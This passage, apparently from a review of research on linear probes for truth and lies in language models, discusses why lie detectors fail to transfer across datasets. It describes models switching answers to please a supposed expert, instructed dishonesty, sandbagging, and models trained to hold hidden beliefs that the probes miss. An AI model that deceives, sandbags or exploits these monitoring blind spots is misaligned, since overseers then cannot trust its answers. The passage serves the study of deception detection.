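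The model may depend more on the specific directions than on the shared one. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the specific directions usually increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while shifting them along the shared direction usually reduced it. Both effects were small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, which favours directions learned from factual datasets. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Marks and Tegmark's finding that directions learned from one topic strongly affected answers about another.

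### When the target changes its meaning

Decoders for lies face a further difficulty, because a lie is not the same as a false statement. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B first answered a science question and was then given it again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred another answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. Decoders trained on the five kinds of truth barely detected these lies, with AUCs around 0.55. A single decoder trained on all the datasets did well, so the model did represent the relevant information linearly.

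Chatbot training caused part of the failure. In the 70B model, decoders for definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction had an AUC of 0.74 on the switched answers when the model had only learned to predict text, and 0.62 after it was trained as a chatbot.

In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues then labelled true statements as lies, because they went against what the user had asked for. A decoder trained on this dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The labels reversed the relationship between honesty and factual truth, so a decoder that had learned factual truth would rank the statements in the other datasets backwards even if the model represented truth in exactly the same way across datasets. A score below chance can thus come from the labels as well as from the geometry.

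A small-scale test that a researcher posted on an online forum in 2026 gives a more extreme example. The researcher trained linear decoders for deception on three datasets in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUC was about 0.9 on new examples from the training dataset and 0.47 on the other datasets, where results varied widely. In all five models, decoders trained on role-play had AUCs of only 0.16 to 0.27 on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers.

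The role-play examples were free-form dialogues and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers, so the decoders may have learned features of the format. A decoder trained on the sandbagging data was almost perfect on new examples even in the smallest model, which also suggests that it relied on an easy cue. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, and the small models only processed them as input, so their activations need not have carried any information about lies of their own.

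In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested a related explanation for earlier failures to transfer between kinds of lie, which is that decoders trained on lies the model did not produce itself may learn the wrong features. Other evidence suggests that the kind of lie also matters. UK AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, reports that decoders detect instructed lies better in more capable models. The same decoders do much worse on models that researchers have specially trained to hold hidden beliefs. These two sets of models differ in both their training and how they lie, so the drop can't be attributed to either difference alone.
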